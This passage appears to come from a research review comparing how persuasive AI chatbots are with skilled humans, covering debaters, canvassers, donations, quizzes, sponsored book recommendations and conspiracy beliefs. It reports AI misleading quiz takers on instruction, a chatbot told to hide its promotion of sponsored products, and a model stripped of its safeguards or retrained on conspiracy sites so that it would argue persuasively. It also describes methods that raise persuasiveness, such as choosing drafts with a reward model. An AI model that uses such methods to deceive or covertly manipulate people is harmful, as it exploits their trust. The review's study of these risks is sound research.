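| Professional canvassers (19) | Staff of a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations; saw the issues a week ahead; £140 an hour plus cash prizes | 6.9 |
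| Selected laypeople (87) | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament; cash prizes | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters (56) | World championship debaters; chose and researched their issues; about five practice conversations; £1,000 bonuses on offer | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters (43) | Debaters from the group above who returned after using a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Average over the first two studies | 13.9 |

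AI led the elite debaters by 6.0 points (interval 4.6 to 7.4) in the first study, where they competed side by side. The 4.6-point lead given earlier comes from pooling all three attitude studies. AI led the canvassers by 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) in the third study.

Among people who began by opposing the stance they were assigned, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

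AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. The humans' choice of approach didn't seem to explain the lead. In 71% of conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI was 6.0 points more persuasive than they were.

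### Coaching the debaters

Before the first study, the debaters had practised persuading real people but had received no feedback on how persuasive they were. This was a serious handicap, because even a gifted persuader can't learn much without knowing which attempts worked. For the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave returning debaters a tool that showed their past performance, let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, and showed what the AI would have said at key moments in their own conversations.

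The debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer than before and contained more factual claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point compared with their own earlier results (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so they may not have improved at all. (The gap between the two debater rows in the table is slightly larger, partly because not everyone returned.) AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive. The debaters matched AI only when it had to write about as briefly and slowly as they did.

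The top of that interval is well below 4.1, so this coaching almost certainly could not have closed the gap. A longer programme might do more. Chess players have studied with computers for decades, and a persuader who had grown up training against AI might argue in ways that these debaters had no time to develop. The result is still hard to dismiss as evidence of what trained humans can do now, because few campaign workers get a personal record of which conversations succeeded, let alone an example of what a better persuader would have said.

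### The narrow band of human skill

The skilled humans came from very different backgrounds but got similar results. Amateurs who had won an online tournament did about as well as canvassers who had held thousands of conversations, and world championship debaters did just over a point better than either. Individuals within each class seemed to differ even less. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the typical standard deviation in true ability at about 0.7 points and, using their model, found no differences among the elite debaters beyond what chance would produce.

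AI scored over 40% higher than the best group of human persuaders, although the human results alone gave good reason to suspect a ceiling. Choosing the best amateurs instead of random laypeople added 2.5 points, switching from those amateurs to champion debaters added 1.1, and coaching may have added about another point. The gains shrank as the persuaders improved, as usually happens near a limit.

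So there was probably a limit on how persuasive people could be when typing in a chat window. Treating that as a limit on persuasion in general is a mistake that is possible wherever only human persuaders have been measured, as in the election research that provides much of the support for the near-ceiling claim.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human's persuasiveness separately. None of the 318 estimates exceeded AI's average (there were 275 people, and the coached debaters counted twice). This sounds as though it rules out a human who could match AI, but the statistical method makes it less conclusive. Elite debaters had about 18 conversations each. If individual changes of attitude have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier invented example, a debater's average over 18 conversations has a standard error of 20/√18, or about 4.7 points. The method treats most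 of such a noisy result as luck and pulls it towards the class average. With a standard deviation in true ability of 0.7, it keeps only

0.7² / (0.7² + 4.7²) ≈ 2%

of the difference. A debater who appeared to be 10 points better than the rest would receive an estimate only about 0.2 points above them.

The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without this adjustment. Three of the 318 estimates exceeded AI's by a margin that would be statistically significant on its own. If everyone had been exactly as good as AI, about 16 would have done so by chance. This is strong evidence that skilled humans rarely match AI in these conversations, but much weaker evidence that nobody can, because chance variation could hide one exceptional debater who had 18 conversations.

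### Which ceilings the result rules out

AI's lead shows that trained humans fall well short of what is possible in a text conversation of this length, at least when the aim is to change a stated opinion on policy. It also refutes the claim that no means of persuasion can exceed the human level for opinions of this kind.

This result does not show how high the limit on persuasion is. An effect of 13.9 points could be close to the maximum for 15 minutes of text, or far below it. After talking to AI, 52% of initial opponents still did not support the stance, so the result does not suggest that AI can persuade anyone of anything. The questionnaire's upper limit is unlikely to explain why AI did better, since if anything it reduced AI's measured effect.

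AI beat the best humans in the experiment, but whether it has passed the human peak depends on who counts as the peak. None of the participants was at the level of Linch's examples, such as Bill Clinton. World championship debaters excel in contests where trained judges decide who argued better. They barely outperformed talented amateurs in this experiment, which suggests that much of their skill did not carry over to changing a stranger's mind.

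The attitude studies do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because nobody in them had to act against their own interests. The human persuaders also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text. A canvassing team with a searchable library of tested answers would be closer to the human opponent Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind for AI, and might have done considerably better.

Even so, the result weakens their argument, because it shows a common kind of persuasion in which trained humans are not near the limit. Anyone who still expects the prediction to hold has to explain why humans would be closer to the limit when more is at stake. People might be more cautious about high-stakes decisions, but that caution would have to hold back AI persuaders more than human ones.

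### Limitations and replies

The people being persuaded were paid volunteers in online studies, and many came back for several conversations. Such people may be unusually willing to read long messages, which would favour AI. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that AI's lead was present in people's first session and was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups they examined, so the result probably doesn't depend on one unusual kind of volunteer. They accept that they can't tell from this how people who would never agree to such a conversation would respond.

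Some participants also dropped out before giving a final answer. In the first two studies, fewer dropped out after talking to an AI than after talking to a human, which could distort the comparison if the missing people were unusually easy or hard to persuade. But only about 5% dropped out, and AI stayed ahead even under the assumptions about them least favourable to it. Tiredness among the human persuaders is not a good explanation for AI's lead either, because their results did not get worse over a run of conversations.

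A more important limitation is that all the persuasion took place in text, so the canvassers couldn't benefit from their face, their voice or their reason for being on someone's doorstep. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, and no gain from adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations. These findings make it less likely that seeing and hearing a human persuader would make up the six points by which the canvassers lost. But neither finding comes from a comparison of in-person canvassers with AI, and the researchers allow that rapport and standing may matter more in settings such as courtrooms and negotiations.

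The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Much persuasion by text is between people who know each other, as when a friend urges someone to vote or a doctor messages a patient. Hackenburg and colleagues have no direct reply to this, but they note that relationships can make such messages unusually effective and that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already trust. Because trust takes time to earn, an average person might be more persuasive than both the AI and the debating champion when talking to their own sister. This would limit where AI's skill matters, though the limit could shrink if people come to trust a chatbot they use every day.

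Human persuaders were not allowed to copy and paste, which kept AI-written text out of their conversations and so protected the comparison. They also could not type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have made people slower than they would be if they could paste in prepared answers. Debaters took about a minute and a half over each message and were as persuasive as an AI that was equally slow and brief, so the ban on pasting may be the restriction that hurt them most. A charity's text-messaging team would normally have a stock of approved replies, so part of AI's lead could disappear against professionals working in their usual way.

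Finally, the experiment left out experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, who Hackenburg and colleagues say may do better than the people they tested. Canvassers, debaters and tournament winners had similar scores, which makes it less likely that another profession would score five points higher in the same text chat. But a good negotiator usually has something to offer, and a politician has a reputation and an audience, so even if such people had agreed to chat with strangers for £140 an hour, they would have lacked much of what makes them persuasive.

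## Where AI's advantage comes from, and whether it is greater skill

In the contest between AI and elite debaters, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. The AI might have won because it argued better or because it said more in the time available. Which explanation is right matters to the near-ceiling claim because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines can far surpass people where speed decides the outcome, as in chess.

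### Slowing the AI down

To investigate this, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned some persuadees in their second study to an AI constrained to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters had in the first study. The targets were 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

Speed was easy to match. The software held back each reply for a random time that averaged about 92 seconds. Length was harder, because models with instructions to write about 51 words often wrote too much or too little. The researchers therefore changed the instruction every day. If E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already complete, the next day's target was

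(E − pM) / (1 − p).

Suppose that 40% of the conversations are complete and a model has averaged 60 words instead of 51. Its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51 if the model met it. In the study, the AI's final average was 55 words, while the coached debaters averaged 59 words and took 110 seconds. The method matched only averages, so an individual AI message could be much longer or shorter than a typical human one.

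The constrained AI was 4.2 percentage points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI (interval 2.8 to 5.5), which left it level with the coached debaters. Because assignment was random, the constraints must have caused the drop. But they combined brevity with delay, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. Testing an AI that sent 294 words after a long wait, or 51 words immediately, would have helped separate the two effects.

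The two sides also weren't perfectly matched, since conversations with the constrained AI averaged 6.4 turns and those with coached debaters averaged 4.7. If the persuader sent one message per turn, the AI wrote about 350 words in a typical conversation and the debater about 280, so the debaters seem to have been slightly more persuasive per word.

AI also has strengths other than speed. The slowed-down AI was about as persuasive as the best group of humans in the experiment, and had roughly twice the effect of random laypeople. In the earlier debates by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponents was more persuasive than ordinary volunteers, while writing less than they did. AI seems to argue better than most people and about as well as a champion debater, and its speed makes it more persuasive than the debater.

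### Counting claims

More words could persuade people by giving them more information. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract every claim in the conversations that could be checked against evidence, whether or not it was true. The software then searched the web to judge each claim's accuracy. The unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12.

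The people being persuaded noticed the loss of information more than any loss of warmth. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the constrained AI's arguments 11.8 points weaker than the unconstrained AI's and how much they had learned 11.8 points lower. Their sense of being understood fell by 6.8 points and their enjoyment by 6.4.

The researchers then compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect in 13 groups of conversations, such as those with elite debaters or with a particular AI model. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups. The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone. It was weaker when the researchers counted only accurate claims, which accounted for 75% of the variation.

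The people being persuaded seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The evidence about claims is correlational, because nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make more or fewer of them. The groups that made more claims also tended to write more, and may have differed in fluency, confidence or relevance. An interested listener might also keep a conversation going, which gives the persuader time to make more claims. Claims predicted persuasion better than words did in an analysis that included both, which makes length a weaker explanation but doesn't rule out every alternative. An R² of 0.89 between 13 averages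 also doesn't mean that counting claims would predict how far any one person moves, because averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of the differences between individuals.

If the drop in claims caused the whole 4.2-point loss, each doubling of claims would add about 2.6 points, since going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. Doubling again to 74 claims would add another 2.6 points, but there is no evidence that the trend continues that far. To make 74 claims at the same density, the AI would have to send nearly 600 words in every reply, and many people would stop reading.

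The same calculation reveals a problem with the claims explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims per conversation by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The constrained AI made 12. At 2.6 points per doubling of claims, the AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points, but they tied. The debaters must have got more out of each claim, or persuaded people in ways that a count of claims misses. A statistical model that included the constrained AI also suggests this. For a given number of claims, humans were an estimated 1.4 points ahead of AI, although the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero.

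Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why claims would matter. Each one might add a little, or the length of the list might make the case look strong. A long list is also more likely to include the one argument that a particular person is open to. Suppose each claim has a 3% chance of being the one that convinces someone. Twelve claims would then convince 31% of people, 37 would convince 68%, and 74 would convince 89%. A persuader who could guess the right argument at the start would need only one claim, so the extra claims would be making up for not knowing which argument would work.

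Another experiment suggests that the kind of information matters as well as the amount. According to UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader and made more arguments. But one of the researchers thought concrete practical help, such as recommending specific vegan brands or universities, was a main factor in its success. The human persuaders were better at asking questions to learn about the other person.

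### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

If AI is more persuasive than humans because it provides more information, that might also explain why some AI systems are more persuasive than others. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues examined this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), using conversations between 19 language models and 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and what the models knew about each person.

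| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.59 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, open models | 2.32 |
| The same method, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
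| Personal information about the persuadee | 0.43 |

The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a persuader may not need access to the largest systems.

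The benefit was much smaller for the leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much. However, the ordinary training companies give their models after the initial stage could make a large difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although they were probably about the same size. That is slightly more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

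Models instructed to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or use deep canvassing were less persuasive than models instructed to give facts. Those told to use deep canvassing were also less persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as they could. This is compatible with the success of human deep canvassers in Florida, because exchanging personal stories may not work when one side is an AI with no personal life to talk about.

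Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them produce more claims. Across different instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. At that rate, the unconstrained AI in the later experiment, which made 25 more claims than the constrained one, would have been 7.5 points more persuasive, but the observed difference was 4.2 points. The experiments differed in many ways, but a smaller difference would be expected if each additional claim adds less as the number of claims grows.

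Some of the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Across all the models, the fact-checking software rated 81% of claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Choosing the most promising drafts also reduced accuracy in the open models, by 2.2 points. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive options they tried would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

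False claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than a cause of persuasion. When the researchers told one Llama model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But in Anthropic's experiment with written arguments, the model was most persuasive when its instructions allowed it to invent facts.

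### Size, training and the limits of a single message

Larger models have less of an advantage in a single message, which gives them less room than a conversation. In their earlier experiment with single messages, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the best commercial models of early 2024 were not significantly more persuasive than a model with only 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). None of the 24 models wrote messages that were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones. The best-fitting curve implied that a model 100 times larger than the researchers' conservative estimate for the leading models would gain only about 1.25 points.

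Coherence and staying on topic were the only features the researchers examined that significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Features such as length, readability and emotional language did not. All the messages had to be roughly the same length, so even a very capable model had little opportunity to persuade people by writing more.

A newer study of training found a different pattern from the *Science* study. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model in stages and had 835 Americans read its texts on ten political issues. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, which increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. A final stage, which trained the model to prefer the more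 persuasive of two arguments, had no detectable further effect.

Imitation therefore helped in this experiment, although it had made little difference in the conversations. One possible reason is that the model had just been trained to write conspiracy web pages and may not have been good at arguing for a policy, so further training could have restored basic competence rather than added unusual skill. The final stage reused arguments from the same collection, so the model had little new to learn from. The study was also not preregistered, and its GPT-4 texts were no more persuasive than a neutral text, which conflicts with many other experiments. The study shows that training can matter, but it is a poor guide to how much more persuasive the best models could become.

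Some evidence also goes against the idea that facts are what persuade people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the fact-based instructions that had worked best in the *Science* study. In conversations with Americans about the minimum wage and immigration, these instructions made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but GPT-5 much less so. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20 points when simply told to persuade, but by only 11 when told to use information.

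Chen and colleagues also had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. How prominently a chatbot used sources, evidence and numbers was almost unrelated to how much people's views changed. Views tended to change less when the chatbot rebutted the other person, and most when it suggested a concrete action, such as signing a petition or calling a representative, although a chatbot may be more likely to suggest this to someone who already agrees.

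These ratings make it harder to treat information as a general formula for persuasion, although they don't directly contradict the counts of claims. A chatbot can make 30 factual claims without naming a source or quoting a figure. An instruction that makes one model more persuasive can also make another less persuasive, and this study covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the British conversations.

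The experiment is also another example of AI persuading more people while presenting more material. On immigration, the chatbots moved 20% of people to the side they argued for, while a campaign video moved 13.5%. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words and could respond to objections.

### Confidence and arguing back

AI might also be more persuasive because it sounds more certain. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people followed Claude's advice on 67.5% of questions and a human persuader's on 59.9%. The 2026 version of the study attributes part of this gap to "maximisers", words such as "completely" and "totally" that express extreme conviction. Claude used them more densely than humans did, and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used them.

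The researchers estimated how much of Claude's lead each feature of its writing explained. Maximisers, which express confidence, accounted for about 1.4 points of a lead of nearly 8. Word count accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so the estimate was not statistically significant. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and humans about 14. Because almost every AI conversation was much longer than almost every human one, the analysis can hardly separate the effect of length from the effects of other differences between the AI and humans, so these results don't show that confidence matters and length doesn't.

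Other results make it doubtful that confidence explains AI's lead over experts. DeepSeek's model used even more maximisers than Claude but was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall. In the contest with debaters and laypeople, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer maximisers than the humans, and that adjusting for the language of conviction did not reduce its lead. Confidence may be more useful in a quiz, where it is a clue to whether your partner knows the answer. Even there it has a drawback, because people who had firmly rejected a wrong answer from Claude followed its advice less often afterwards.

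People may also behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments, conducted with Jung, in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it had no real opinions. Tomaino concludes that participants saw little point in arguing with an AI.

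In the contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues, many persuadees could have guessed that their partner was an AI from an instant 294-word reply. The constraint also raised the AI's rating for human-likeness by 7.5 points, so some of the 4.2-point loss could have come from people arguing back more against what seemed to be a person. If so, the constraint removed more than the AI's ability to supply information, and a human mistaken for an AI might gain some of the same advantage.

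Long, rapid messages could also leave people less opportunity to think of objections and argue back. Psychologists usually expect opinions formed with little thought to fade sooner. But after five to ten months, 14% of AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the human effect. The human effect was by then too small to distinguish from zero, so the exact percentages mean little, but there is no sign in them that AI's influence was more superficial.

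### Whether speed counts as skill

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of these findings. A champion debater and a language model did equally well once they wrote at about the same length and pace. With single messages of similar length, no model clearly beat the human writers, and choosing the best of a dozen drafts improved the leading models' results by less than a point. We would expect roughly this pattern if skilled humans already get most of the persuasion possible from a given number of words. On this reading, AI won because it was faster, and people could catch up with better tools, such as a library of prepared answers.

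But there may be no such limit per word. Language models learned to write from human text, which could explain why they match humans just as well as a shared limit could. The constrained AI was also using a strategy designed for long replies full of facts. Nobody had trained it to persuade people in 51 words, and a model trained by trying this on thousands of people might do better.

Even if humans are near the limit of persuasion per word, the debaters were well below the limit for a whole conversation, which is what changes a person's mind. The amount of relevant material they could produce in the time seems to have limited them. A machine can produce more, but it can't reduce the role of chance, and the persuadees were no more predictable when they talked to AI.

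The speed advantage involves more than fast typing. To write a useful 294-word reply, a persuader has to understand what the other person said, recall relevant facts and put them in a sensible order. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, which is slower than many people type, so they probably spent much of the time reading and thinking. If an AI slowed to a human pace persuaded no better than people, that would not show that people are near the ceiling, just as slowing a calculator to a clerk's pace would not show that clerks are near the limit of arithmetic.

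A spoken contest could help separate speed from other kinds of skill. At 150 words a minute, a debater could say about 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54 words, while the AI would have to slow down enough for people to follow it. If AI wins mainly by producing more words, most of its lead over the debaters should disappear. If the lead remains, AI must be doing something else better, such as fitting more useful facts into the same number of words.

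## Whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests

AI's lead over skilled humans is best established for opinions that people can change without losing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will have no meaningful lead over trained humans in persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A study tests this prediction only if the people being persuaded had something to lose and trained humans attempted the same task. Several recent experiments meet one of these conditions, but hardly any meet both.

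People can act against their interests with or without knowing it. A man who puts his savings into a fake investment fund only has to believe, falsely, that it will make him rich. A soldier who volunteers for a suicidal mission knows what he is giving up, and has to decide that something matters more than his life. The prediction, as worded, covers both. Experiments are much better suited to cases like the investor's, because researchers can pay people for right answers and then have someone mislead them.

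### Being misled in a paid quiz

Liu and colleagues took this approach in the quiz experiment in which Claude out-persuaded humans. In February 2025 they gave 888 Americans ten two-choice questions each. Some questions were trivia, some paired the right answer with an invented one, and some were about the near future, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The others discussed each question by text with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

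People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The table shows how accurate the others were.

| Partner | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was better than the human persuaders both at helping people and at misleading them. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude recommended it and 35.4% of the time when a human did, a lead of 10.3 percentage points for Claude (interval 5.9 to 14.8). When Claude argued for the right answer, its lead was only 3.5 points. The larger lead for wrong answers doesn't necessarily mean that AI is especially good at misleading people, because people who already get 70% right have more room to get worse than to improve.

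Each persuader was as likely to help as to mislead, so averaging across each row gives the overall effect of having a partner. Quiz takers with a human partner got about 70.2% right, the same as people working alone. Those with Claude got about 68.8%, so its advice was, on average, slightly worse than no advice.

The mistakes could cost people money, but not much. Everyone received £5 for taking part, and the 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers with partners each won a £10 bonus. The bonuses averaged about 71p per person, so someone Claude misled on every question lost a small chance of winning £10. The human persuaders also had a reason to try, because they competed for £10 bonuses, but they were ordinary participants with no training in persuasion. In this quiz, then, AI beat motivated amateurs at causing small losses that people didn't notice.

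In a second study, 374 people worked with DeepSeek v3 and 185 worked alone. Questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. When DeepSeek argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. On question types used in both studies, people followed DeepSeek's wrong answers 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the human persuaders in the earlier study. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

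Claude's persuasive advantage over humans also shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points on the first to roughly four on the tenth. The humans were as persuasive at the end as at the beginning. Claude became less persuasive mainly when it argued for wrong answers. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite its arguments followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. Staying that confident despite a human persuader's arguments made almost no difference. If Claude's lead had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared within about four more questions. That would matter for larger losses, because persuading someone to hand over their savings usually takes more than one conversation.

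### Advisers who are always wrong

The quiz takers' growing suspicion suggests that people can learn to ignore an AI that misleads them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that this depends on whether people find out the right answers.

Psychology students first answered 30 puzzles, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In one experiment, an AI adviser argued for either the right answer in all of the first four conversations or the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer to a question the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average.

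Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation. Among them, an adviser that had been right all four times talked 67% out of a correct answer, and one that had been wrong all four times still talked 21% out of theirs. Among students who received no feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. The adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of them, and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%.

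The quiz takers in the earlier experiment also had to wait until the end for the answers, yet they became warier. The questions may explain the difference. Many people know that Darwin sailed on the Beagle, so they can tell when an adviser is wrong about it. Jones and colleagues chose puzzles that people find hard, and students got only about half of them right on their own. People may be able to resist a bad adviser on subjects they know well, where they least need advice. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice often comes late or not at all.

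Students who did get feedback could tell that an adviser was unreliable, but not why. After an adviser had been wrong four times, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. Someone who thinks an adviser is careless may still trust its intentions, which is dangerous if the adviser is working against them.

Another of the experiments compared GPT-5 with human persuaders, but it left out the adviser that was always wrong. When the adviser argued for a false answer in the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of people and human advisers persuaded 33%. The human advisers were paid volunteers who often didn't know the answers, so this was an easy contest for an AI that had learned a great deal of physics. The only thing at stake in the answers seems to have been the satisfaction of being right.

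### Giving a bonus to charity

Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment comes closer to a fair test, because the humans were professionals doing a version of their own job. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023 and raised £824,297 for it. The canvassers' pay and prizes were the same as in the attitude study. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. After a text conversation lasting a median of ten minutes, each of 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

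Compared with a control group that discussed something unrelated, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more of their bonus (interval 1.5 to 11.6), and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 points more (16.6 to 26.0). The canvassers raised an extra 7p per person and the AI an extra 21p. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and its donors also gave larger amounts.

The canvassers' poor results are hard to reconcile with the idea that trained humans are near the limit of persuasion in general. But a gift of 21p to Save the Children is weak evidence that an AI can get people to act against their own interests. The money came from a bonus, and people who gave it all away still kept their ordinary payment for taking part. Many people want to help children and are glad to have done so. If a donor learns what her pound can buy and decides she would rather give it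 than keep it, she has acted on her own values with better information. Her gift is against her interests only if those interests are purely financial, and by that standard buying someone a birthday present is too.

The small size of the request may also have hidden some of the canvassers' skill. AppcoUK's real campaigns for the charity raised an average of about £36.50 per donor. Getting that much from a stranger may take abilities, such as building trust face to face, that matter little in a text conversation where the most anyone can give is £1. The experiment can't show whether the AI would have kept its lead if it had asked for £36.50 of people's own money.

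A donation would be better evidence of persuasion against someone's interests if the donor later regretted it or had opposed the cause beforehand. The only follow-up came about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' conversations had a detectable effect on how much people gave. This suggests the original influence was temporary, but it doesn't show whether anyone regretted the first donation.

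### Signing petitions and choosing books

In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who signed had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. But most of those the AI persuaded to sign already supported the petition, so it got them to act on their own opinions, which is nearly the opposite of getting them to act against their interests. The experiments also had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether a good campaigner would have done worse.

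These studies matter to the prediction mainly because they found no correlation between changing attitudes and changing behaviour. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, the amount people said they had learned strongly predicted how far their attitudes moved (a correlation of 0.87) but not whether they signed (−0.15). AI seems to owe much of its lead over debaters to supplying information, so we can't assume that its success in changing opinions extends to actions. The donation experiment shows that AI can also beat professionals at getting people to act, but only when acting costs a few pence.

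A result from the second study gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. The researchers gave the AI eight strategies, including one that combined the others, and each raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. If almost any competent appeal wins about the same number of signatures, an exceptionally skilled persuader may have little to add. But the same models carried out all eight strategies, so the similarity may only show that these models do about equally well whichever strategy they use.

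The first study also tested whether AI could persuade people to give money or effort. Among people who had a bonus of £2 to £4, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 12p. People could also raise more money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The AI increased this by an average of 2.3 clicks, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded. People seemed much more willing to sign a petition than to do a boring task for the same cause.

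Companies have an obvious motive to steer shoppers towards products that may not suit them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, little more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot simply listed the sponsored books first, 26.8% chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote them, the figure rose to 61.2%.

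Warning people in advance and labelling the books as sponsored reduced the share who chose a sponsored book only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide what it was doing, the share was lower, at 40.7%, but only 14.6% of people said they had noticed any bias.

It is less clear that anyone lost out. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the rest. The researchers then offered people $1 in place of their book, and between 61% and 70% took the dollar, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot must have created real interest in the books, because people it had steered were as likely to keep their choice as people who had chosen more freely. But many readers may have been almost indifferent between several books, in which case a chatbot could change their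 choice without leaving them worse off.

Salvi and colleagues also measured something close to regret by revealing which books were sponsored and then letting people choose again between the book and the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points among those a chatbot had actively tried to persuade. Roughly a third had originally kept their book, so about one in seven of them changed their mind. The rest still chose the book over the dollar. The experiment doesn't show whether AI sells better than a person could, because no human bookseller took part.

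### Talking people into conspiracy theories

False beliefs can harm people long after a conversation ends, for example if they refuse treatment because they think doctors are hiding a cure. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking to GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues then tested whether AI could also increase such belief in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026).

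In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was also about equally effective in both directions.

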